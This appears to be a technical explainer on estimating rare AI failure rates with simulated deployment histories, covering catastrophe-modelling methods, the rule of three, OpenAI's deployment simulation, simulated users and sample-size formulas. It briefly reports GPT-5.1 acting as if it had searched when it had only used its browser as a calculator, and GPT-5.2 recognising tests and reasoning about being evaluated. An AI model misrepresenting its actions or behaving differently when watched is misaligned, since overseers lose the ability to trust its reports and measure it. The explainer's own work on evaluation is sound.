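# Estimating rare AI failure rates from simulated deployment histories

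## What a simulated deployment history is for

A simulated deployment history is an artificial record of an AI system in use. Researchers fit a computer model to real usage, use it to generate a long run of requests, responses and failures, and count the failures. The aim is to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Insurers have used this method for hurricanes and earthquakes for decades, because the historical record has too few extreme losses to estimate their frequency directly. AI systems need such estimates because they are used so heavily that even very rare failures can occur.

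### The problem of scale

Suppose a chatbot does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of ten million. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A pre-release test of a million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of including a failure. A billion conversations after release would include about a hundred failures.

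| Conversations | Expected failures at 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | practically 100% |

The bottom row is an ordinary workload. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so one conversation per user would reach it. Most safety tests are near the top of the table. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for deployed models. They also point out that this gap matters even when the test queries come from the same mix as real ones. A small beta test with typical users can therefore miss rare failures that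 would appear in deployment.

Testers can look for rare failures by writing difficult or hostile prompts, and this often works. But they learn little from such prompts about how often a failure will occur among ordinary users. Deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past conversations, avoids this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied it using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message (they call the retained part a prefix) and had the new model write the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method as tested cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The one-in-ten-million failure is fifty times rarer than that, if we count one message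 per conversation.

### The basic terms

A deployment history records the requests or situations that an AI system encountered over a period of real use, and what it did. A synthetic log is an artificial deployment history, and the generator is the fitted model or procedure that produces it. Generators range from a single formula for the number of incidents in a year to a language model that imitates users.

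A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, and it means little without the unit. Even one failure in ten million conversations amounts to a hundred failures a year for a service with a billion conversations a year. A tail rate is the rate of an event so rare that the real record contains few or no examples of it.

A simulated year is one possible version of the coming year of service, with a year's traffic. The return period of an event is one divided by its yearly probability, so a 1-in-250-year event has a 0.4% chance of happening in any given year.

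### Ten thousand versions of next year

Simulations of this kind often run to 10,000 years or more, but each simulated year is a possible version of the same calendar year. The convention comes from catastrophe modelling, the branch of insurance that estimates losses from natural disasters. Its main document is the year loss table, a long list of simulated years with the losses that fall in each. Year 1 might contain two storms, year 2 one small flood, and year 3 nothing. The year being simulated is usually this one or the next, because insurance contracts mostly run for a year.

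Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, which documents a software platform for such models, describes the goal as simulating 10,000 years of activity under current conditions, rather than re-creating the last 10,000 years. The modeller first builds a set of possible events, each with an intensity and a probability, then works out the damage each would do to the insured buildings, and from that the insurer's loss. Conditions stay the same from one simulated year to the next, so an analyst could shuffle the years without changing any result.

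When the table's 10,000 years are ranked from worst to best, the fortieth shows the loss that the insurer has a 0.4% chance of reaching or exceeding next year. This is called the 1-in-250-year loss, but such losses don't follow a schedule. Over 250 real years of unchanged conditions, the chance of at least one would be about 63%, and several could occur close together. An AI service is unlikely to run unchanged for even 250 weeks, so for AI a return period such as 250 years is only a short way to write a small annual probability.

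For an AI service, the equivalent of an insurer's simulated loss table is a synthetic log that assigns each incident to a numbered year. An operator can use it to estimate the average number of incidents a year, the chance of a year above some threshold, or the worst single incident to plan for. It has the same weakness as the insurer's table. Oasis LMF notes that real data exist only at the lower return periods, and that different developers' models give considerably different losses. Users therefore have to rely partly on expertise to judge the results for the rarest events.

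### What a clean test shows: the rule of three

A developer who runs n test conversations without a failure can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, but not that it is zero.

The derivation takes three lines. Let p be the true rate, and look for the value of p at which a clean run of n independent trials would have had only a 5% chance:

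(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

Any rate above 3/n would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20, it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

A million clean conversations therefore support an upper bound of three failures per million. On a service with a billion conversations a year, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a year. The developer needs 30 million clean conversations to lower the bound to one in ten million (fourth row of the table above), and three billion to lower it to one in a billion.

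The rule is used mainly in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Some of the surgeons had already declared their technique the method of choice. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

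People misuse the rule of three when they treat its bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case from Smith's family. A newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme that had previously produced about 13,000 results, all correct negatives. The rule of three caps the test's false-positive rate at 3/13,000. Using that cap, the child's chance of having the disorder was 1.8%, but using the paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The cap looked cautious, yet it made the disorder seem about a third as likely. An operator who gives a generator 3/n as its failure rate makes a related mistake. The synthetic logs will then show failures at roughly the highest rate the tests allow, and anyone who reads them as a forecast will be misled.

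### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers dealt with this arithmetic long before chatbots. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

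Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate something similar, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also weak evidence, because distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often, with small risks of error either way, takes about three failures, or 342 years with the 10,000 copies.

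The plan does not work even if engineers fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight controller is, since a developer can run many test conversations at once. More testing is therefore possible for AI than under their original limit, but it is still limited by how many answers the developer can generate and judge. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an output often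 takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini came at the problem from the side of belief: how confident should an observer be after a perfect test? For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should give it even odds of running another t₀ hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion more require a billion first. An observer with prior knowledge can justify better odds, but the conclusion then depends mainly on that knowledge. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the system has even odds of lasting a million more must have more or less believed that before testing.

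They also considered whether other evidence could supply that belief, including the developer's track record, formal proofs and redundant versions of the program, and judged that combining these would raise the demonstrable level of reliability only slightly. Better statistical methods would not help either, because the problem was what they called the "paucity of evidence". They cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults can go undetected through any feasible test. Testing also has to use inputs that match real use, which is hard to arrange when the same software can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another.

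Standards writers have largely accepted the point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

This argument still applies when a generator is used, because every synthetic log comes from the real record plus the generator's assumptions and contains no new evidence about how the system fails. A generator is useful for working out how often the rates and patterns that the real record does support will combine into a year the operator could not cope with.

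### Five incidents in two years

The logs of a hypothetical AI service show five serious incidents in two years, an average of 2.5 a year. Its operator can investigate and repair a handful a year and wants to know the chance of a year with ten or more.

Counting can't give a useful estimate of the yearly chance, because the record covers only two years and neither came close to ten. The rule of three doesn't help either, because its approximation is inaccurate at n = 2 and the exact formula only puts the yearly chance below about 78%, with 95% confidence.

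The simplest generator treats incidents as independent and equally likely at any moment, so the number of incidents in a year follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. The probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!, and each simulated year is one random draw from this distribution. On average, 10,000 draws would divide as follows.

| Incidents in the year | Simulated years out of 10,000 |
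|---|---|
| 0 | 821 |
| 1 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 2,565 |
| 3 | 2,138 |
| 4 | 1,336 |
| 5 | 668 |
| 6 to 9 | 417 |
| 10 or more | 3 |

The chance of a year with ten or more incidents is about 0.028%, a return period of roughly 3,600 years. The operator could skip the simulation for a generator this simple, because the formula gives the answer directly. Simulation is worthwhile when incidents cluster, differ in severity or rise with traffic, and no convenient formula covers the combination.

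Four things can make the 0.028% wrong. Sampling error comes from simulating a finite number of years. A run that yields three bad years could easily have yielded one or five, and more simulation reduces this error. Fitting error comes from having little real data, here the five incidents behind the figure of 2.5, and more simulation doesn't reduce it. Model error comes from a generator that has the wrong form or omits a kind of event that really occurs, such as a faulty update that causes eight incidents in a week. Drift is change over time in the users, tasks, tools, settings or AI model, which makes the two logged years a poorer guide to the next one.

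## How synthetic deployment logs are generated

Generators differ mainly in how much of the deployment they simulate. An event model produces a list of incidents with dates and severities, but no information about the conversations behind them. Deployment simulation produces new replies to real past conversations. Other generators can produce whole sessions by using language models to simulate the users or the software tools that an AI agent works with.

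| Generator | Real data that goes in | What it invents | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model | Dates, kinds and severities of past incidents | Which incidents fall in each simulated year | Numbered years of incidents |
| Deployment simulation | Past conversations up to a user's message | The next reply | A failure rate per reply |
| Simulated tools | Past agent sessions, code and tool replies | The agent's actions and the tools' replies | Agent sessions |
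| Simulated users | Task descriptions, sometimes sample messages | Both sides of the conversation | Whole conversations |

### Event models

The generator in the five-incident example drew only the number of incidents in each year. A fuller log also needs a date and a severity for each one, since ten incidents spread over a year are easier to handle than ten in a week. If λ is the average number of incidents a year in the real log, the generator builds each simulated year as follows:

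1. Draw the number of incidents, n, from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
2. Give each of the n incidents a random date, weighted towards busy months if traffic varies.
3. Give each incident a kind, in proportion to how often that kind appears in the real log, and a severity from a distribution fitted to past incidents of that kind.
4. Save the incidents under the year's number and go back to step 1.

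Some modellers randomly sample the time between incidents instead. With a constant rate of λ incidents per year, each gap is −ln(u)/λ years, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This takes more bookkeeping, but it lets the rate change after an incident, for example when the operator withdraws a faulty update.

The Poisson distribution assumes that incidents are independent, but incidents on an AI service often aren't. In August 2025 a bug at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The bad answers also clustered by user, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. These were lapses in quality, but safety failures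 could also share a cause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that when a widely used model fails, every policyholder that relies on it can have a claim at once.

The usual remedy is to let the rate vary from year to year. Before step 1, the generator draws a multiplier θ for each year from a gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers) with mean 1 and variance v. Step 1 then uses θλ as its mean. A few years get a large multiplier, which makes every kind of incident more likely. *Modelling clustering of natural hazard phenomena* (Khare, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) gives the resulting distribution of yearly counts, which is negative binomial with mean λ and variance λ + vλ². When v is zero, the variance equals the mean and the distribution is Poisson again.

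For the service with 2.5 incidents a year, the choice of v matters a great deal.

| v | Variance of the yearly count | Chance of ten or more incidents | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 2.5 | 0.028% | 3,600 years |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.16% | 630 years |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.1% | 89 years |
| 1 | 8.75 | 3.5% | 29 years |

Every row averages 2.5 incidents a year. Clustering concentrates incidents in bad years, so quiet years become more common. At v = 0.4, 18% of years have no incidents, compared with 8% under Poisson. The answer changes more than a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the operator has only two yearly totals, too few to tell which row is right.

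Insurers have longer records to work from. Khare and colleagues studied 135 of the most intense European windstorms between 1972 and 2010, and found that the variance of the yearly counts was 1.39 times the mean. Four severe storms occurred in 1990 alone. Over 100,000 simulated years, a Poisson model gave a return period of well over 5,000 years for a year whose fourth-worst storm was as bad as that of 1990. A model that clustered only the most severe fifth or so of storms put the return period between 500 and 1,000 years. The shorter return period is more believable, because such a year occurred within a 39-year record. But Khare and colleagues tried many settings until one fitted that same record, so the model was fitted partly to the year it was then used to explain.

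An AI operator rarely has even 39 data points. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions and finds no loss history for estimating how strongly extreme AI losses coincide. It recommends using the figure from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and model updates that worsened performance.

Even a good incident log may not show which incidents shared a cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Someone fitting a generator to the complaints alone could easily have mistaken the effects of three changes for random variation.

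The gamma multiplier raises the rate for a whole year, but a bad update does its damage in days. If timing matters, the generator can first draw the causes, such as the year's faulty updates, and then draw a burst of incidents for each one.

Even with these refinements, an event model can produce only the kinds of failure on its list. According to Oasis LMF, catastrophe modellers avoid this limit by building events from scientific first principles. A storm model can therefore include a hurricane stronger than any on record. AI developers have no comparable theory of how their models fail, so an unprecedented kind of incident appears in the log only if someone thinks of it and guesses its rate.

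### Deployment simulation

The rates in an event model come from past incidents, so it is little help with an AI model that nobody has used yet. Deployment simulation instead collects the new model's behaviour directly.

Williams and colleagues first draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent traffic, so that each type of request appears about as often as in real use. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, then answers each message from its prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.

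An automated audit searches these replies for misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers add any important new behaviour to their list, which had 20 categories for GPT-5.4, from fabricated facts to help with violent crime. They then freeze the grader for each category, in this case a set of instructions to another model, GPT-5 Thinking. If the grader changed between the forecast and the check after release, the researchers could not tell whether a different count came from the model or the grader.

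The last step before release is to count the flagged replies. If the graders flag 30 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. When they flag none, a forecast of zero would be too strong, so Williams and colleagues use (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N the number examined. With no flags in 200,000 replies, this gives 0.25 per 100,000. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic. Most forecasts have turned out roughly right, but a few were badly wrong.

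The conversation is real up to and including the user's last message, and only the reply is new. The method's great strength is that nobody has to imagine what users will ask. However, it simulates only a single turn. Any earlier replies came from the older model, and the user was reacting to those, so the simulation can't show whether the new model would have confused or provoked the user two messages earlier. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders label only the final reply, so a harm that builds up over a long conversation could still go uncounted.

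Williams and colleagues also limited the sample for their main experiments to users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with a file attached. A failure that mostly happens with uploaded files would have had no suitable prefix in this sample.

Sampling replies independently gives a failure rate per reply, with no dates or years. To simulate years, an operator has to multiply that rate by the expected traffic and pass the result to an event model. For example, a failure rate of one in 200,000 replies, on a service that sends 500,000 replies a year, gives λ = 2.5 expected failures a year. The event model also has to supply any clustering of failures, because independently sampled replies don't reflect events such as a faulty update next year.

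### Simulated tools

Replaying conversations is much harder when the AI system acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to open files, run programs and fetch data, and each result affects what it does next. Recorded results are enough only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems instead is risky because it could leak data or break something.

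OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write the reply that each tool would have given. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, choosing from sessions for which they had the full state of the code. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including temporary faults;
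- the codebase as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and the replies to them;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged to be real. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid improved realism by itself, and the gains added up.

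This is a strong result for a hard setting, but it depends on the judge. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, improving the simulator and the judge in turn, and a different judge might detect things this one missed. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a very different path, which is when its behaviour is hardest to predict. In another check that bears more directly on failure rates, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.4's own past sessions, and the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

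### Simulated users

When a language model plays the user, the conversation is no longer limited to a single turn, because the simulated user can respond to whatever the new model does. The whole conversation can also be generated without a real person. Several recent studies have measured how much the absence of a real person matters. Two of them used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a customer played by a language model.

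In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people acting as customers with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people, but as little as 22.2% of the time with simulated customers.

The transcripts help to explain the difference. Only 1% of the turns written by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start. When something went wrong, they were more likely to suggest another approach and less likely to blame the agent. All this made them easier to serve than the difficult customers who often cause an agent's failures.

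Zhou and colleagues also scored simulated customers out of 100 for their similarity to people, combining six measures that covered conversational behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Even a high score would give limited reassurance about rare failures, because the behavioural measures compare averages. A simulator could match the average length and politeness of real messages yet never produce the odd request that triggers a one-in-a-million failure.

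The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, which makes it hard to correct. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people for 18 tasks chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Across the difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with US participants differed from the simulated rate by 15.1 percentage points on average. With people, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, but 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

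Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with perfect simulated customers, because Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, which can happen partly through bad luck. Bad luck doesn't explain the shortfall on the easier tasks.

They also found that the size of the error depended on the real user's dialect. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group. A log made with these simulated customers would therefore misstate the failure rate most for people the agent already serves worse.

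Better instructions have not been enough to make simulators write like real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a user with a search question wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as theirs. A classifier trained to spot artificial messages scored 0.88, meaning it would rank a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one 88% of the time. The researchers tried asking for terse messages, revising the instructions repeatedly and supplying real messages as examples, but a classifier working on whole sessions still scored at least 0.85. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings, which made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

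*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when researchers evaluate assistants over several turns. Zhou and colleagues also recommend them for broad comparisons between agents, provided that people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. The favourable and critical views are compatible because ranking agents and estimating failure rates have different requirements. To rank two agents, a developer needs simulated users who are about equally easy on both. If those users are too easy on both, the ranking can still be correct, but the estimated failure rates will be too low.

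### When the model can recognise a test

Realism also matters because an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If the requests in a log are obviously artificial, the model might behave better than it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of transcripts from deployment simulation. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

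A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it did. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating on a task, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more broadly in 62% and 76% of samples from the same tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, the rates of both kinds of reasoning were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

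Those simulated deployments probably passed for real use because they used real prefixes from ordinary chat. Conversations with simulated users don't have this advantage. If a classifier can identify the artificial messages, the model under test may be able to as well. If the model then behaves more carefully, the synthetic log will understate the failure rate, no matter how many years it covers.

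## How many simulated years a stable estimate needs

Running the same generator twice with different random numbers produces different synthetic logs and different estimates. This variation is sampling error, the only one of the four errors in the five-incident example that more computing reduces. We can predict its size with simple formulas if we assume for now that the generator is exactly right.

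### Counting bad years

Suppose a bad year has a return period of T years, so each simulated year has a 1/T chance of being bad. A run of N independent simulated years will contain N/T bad ones on average. The actual count varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(N × (1/T) × (1 − 1/T)), the usual formula for independent yes-or-no trials. Dividing this by the average count gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true probability:

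√((T − 1)/N) ≈ √(T/N)

The same expression appears throughout the literature on rare events. *Safe Start* (2026) gives the relative error of a single draw as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of the event, and notes that the required sample becomes enormous when p is tiny. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges the formula to show that a relative error of δ requires a sample of size N = 1/(pδ²). With p = 1/T and δ = 10%, N is 100T.

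A run of 10,000 simulated years will contain about 40 occurrences of a 1-in-250-year event, with a standard error of 16%. About 95% of such runs would contain between 28 and 52, so an operator with only one run could estimate the return period at anywhere from 190 to 360 years.

| Return period | Years for 20% error | Years for 10% error | Years for 5% error | Years for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
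| 100 years | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 250 years | 6,250 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 years | 25,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 3,600 years | 90,000 | 360,000 | 1.4 million | 36 million |

Each column corresponds to a fixed number of bad years. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 bad years, no matter how rare they are, and halving that error takes four times as many.

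The last row is the service with 2.5 incidents a year. Under the Poisson generator, the probability of a year with ten or more incidents was 1 in 3,600, and a run of 10,000 years estimates it with an error of 60%. If incidents cluster with v = 0.4, the return period T falls to 89 years and the error for the same run falls to 9%. The operator can't know the right N until a pilot run gives a rough value for T.

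A desktop computer can simulate a million years with a simple event model in seconds. Running the AI model for every reply takes far more computation. On a service that sends 500,000 replies a year, 25,000 simulated years would require 12.5 billion replies. Deployment simulation is therefore used only to estimate the failure rate, and an event model is used to simulate the years.

### The size of a rare loss

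Often the operator instead fixes the probability, say 0.1% a year, and wants to know how large a loss corresponds to it. As with an insurer's loss table, the operator ranks the N simulated yearly losses, here from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position Np, where p is the probability that a year's loss stays below the loss being estimated. For the 1-in-1,000-year loss, p is 0.999.

Zhang (2022), in *Required Sample Size in Capital Modeling*, gives the number of years that will put this estimate within a margin a of the true value, with 95% confidence:

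N = (1.96 / (a f(x)))² × p(1 − p)

The true loss at that level is x. The density f(x) is the probability per dollar of loss near x, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

Zhang's formula can be derived from positions in the sorted list of simulated losses. The number of losses below x has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), so the estimate is typically off by that many places in the list. Neighbouring losses near x are about 1/(N f(x)) apart. Multiplying the two gives the standard error in dollars, and setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a gives the formula.

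Zhang applied it to a hypothetical mid-sized insurer, adapted from real company models, with $5 billion of investments and $1 billion of property premiums. In a run of 100,000 years, the estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss is typically ten places off in the ranking of simulated losses. Neighboring catastrophe losses near that level are about $6.2 million apart, so the standard error is $62 million and the 95% margin is $122 million. Investment losses are about $0.9 million apart, so their 95% margin is about $18 million.

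Catastrophe losses have a fat tail, meaning that losses far larger than the typical ones remain possible. The few bad years in a run are therefore scattered over a wide range, and hardly any fall near a given level. This low density raises N, the number of simulated years needed. If the gaps between losses double, the run has to be four times as long to give an equally stable estimate.

| Quantity | Margin | Years needed, catastrophe losses | Years needed, investment losses |
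|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $2 million | 9,100 | 74,700 |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | $100 million | 149,700 | 3,200 |
| 1-in-2,000-year loss | $100 million | 309,800 | 4,300 |
| Average of all losses beyond the 1-in-1,000-year level | $100 million | 456,600 | 4,200 |

Catastrophe losses need a shorter run than investment losses to estimate the average, because they vary less in ordinary years, but one about 50 to 100 times longer to estimate the rare losses. An operator who sees the average incident cost stabilize after 10,000 simulated years therefore has very little evidence that the worst-case figure has stabilized too. According to Zhang, insurers routinely run 100,000 trials, which is fewer than any of the three tail estimates for catastrophes requires.

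The formula is somewhat circular, since f(x) is unknown until someone runs the simulation. To get around this, Zhang did a pilot run of a million simulated years for catastrophes, fitted straight lines through small groups of sorted losses around the level (21 of them, for example), and chose a slightly pessimistic slope.

Error bars made this way are themselves uncertain. In *Simulation Uncertainty*, a presentation for reinsurance actuaries, Marcus (2023) shows that an error bar estimated from O neighbouring losses varies from run to run by about 1/√O, which is 18% for 30 losses and 10% for 100. Marcus recommends using more than 100. For catastrophe reinsurance concentrated in one region or type of disaster, Marcus often finds that more than two million simulated years are needed.

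### A check against a known answer

Sampling error is easiest to measure when the generator's exact answer is already known. CyberShake, a Californian project that calculates ground shaking from the physics of earthquakes, had already simulated the shaking at one site in downtown Los Angeles from all 476,920 earthquake scenarios in its model. In *Implementing Monte-Carlo Earthquake Catalogs in CyberShake*, Azar and Dabaghi (2020) used these simulations to calculate the exact hazard and compared shorter random catalogues with it.

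They generated ten earthquake catalogues at each of seven lengths, from 10,000 to a million years. They mainly compared results at the level of shaking with a 5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of about 975 years. The error reached 17% with 10,000-year catalogues and stayed below 2% with million-year ones. They chose 200,000-year catalogues, which kept errors consistently under 5% and contained about 21,000 earthquakes.

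The √(T/N) formula gives a standard error of 7% for a 975-year event in 200,000 simulated years, while Azar and Dabaghi report a standard deviation of 1.6%. Their figure is probably lower because they averaged the errors over six kinds of shaking, from fast to slow, which lets some of them cancel. An operator interested in a single threshold can't rely on this cancellation, and would need about 390,000 years to bring the standard error down to 5%.

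### Which layer to sample again

Many generators make random draws in stages, with later draws depending on earlier ones. A flood model, for example, first draws the year's floods, then the damage each flood does to each building. Redrawing the damage for the same floods is quick, but drawing more years of floods can be very slow, so the modeller has to decide which is worth doing.

Kaczmarska, Jewson and Bellone (2017), in *Quantifying the sources of simulation uncertainty in natural catastrophe models*, answered this for a European flood model with 50,000 simulated years. With one inner layer, their formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of the average yearly loss is

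σ²(years)/N + σ²(within)/(N × M)

where N is the number of simulated years and M the number of times the model redraws the outcome within each year. The first σ² measures how much the expected loss differs from year to year, and the second how much the loss varies when the year's floods stay the same. The full version has separate terms for flood defences, building locations and damage. Extra years shrink both terms, while extra draws within a year shrink only the second.

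So the choice depends on which variance is larger. For a whole country, nearly all of it came from the years, because random differences between individual buildings cancel out over millions of them. Redrawing the damage was hardly worth the trouble. In a single postcode sector the balance depended on the kind of building:

- For homes, about 80% of the variance typically came from the years and 15% from damage. Drawing the damage ten times per year would cut the standard error by about 7%.
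- For industrial buildings, only 15% came from the years and 75% from damage, so the same ten draws would cut it by about 43%.

The same reasoning applies to rare losses, but their estimates can be less stable where losses jump. Around Bath, England, the model assumed defences built for a 150-year flood. Losses rise sharply when such defences fail, so few simulated years have losses between those with and without a failure, and the standard error peaked at about 9% near the 150-year loss. An AI service with a safeguard that either holds or fails completely could have a similar gap in its losses, and estimating losses near that gap would take more simulated years than their return period suggests.

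### New prompts or repeated replies

A sample of AI replies has the same two layers, with prompts in place of years and replies in place of damage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the corresponding formula. For n prompts with m replies each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/m)/n

where B is the variance between prompts, because some are riskier than others, and W is the variance between replies to the same prompt. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes W twice as large as B. A second reply to each question then cuts the variance by a third and four replies cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

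Those savings assume that the prompts are fixed and that extra replies don't count against the budget. If the budget is a total of R replies, then n = R/m and the variance becomes (mB + W)/R, which is smallest when m is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes, for a related estimate, that one reply per prompt is best as long as new prompts use none of the budget. A developer with millions of logged conversations is in roughly this position.

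An outside auditor with a few hundred prompts can run out of new ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from a multiple-choice test to decide how to spend a budget of model calls. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan added the remaining 170 questions first and then reworded the prompts. A simpler plan that only added questions stopped improving once there were none left to add.

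Repeated replies also help identify which prompts carry any risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many of these requests had a low but nonzero chance of producing harm, which a single reply would usually have missed.

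### Effective sample size

Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so a reused prompt adds less information than a new one. The share of the variance that lies between prompts, ρ = B/(B + W), measures how strong this tendency is. Rearranging the variance formula shows that R replies, in groups of m, are worth only

R / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

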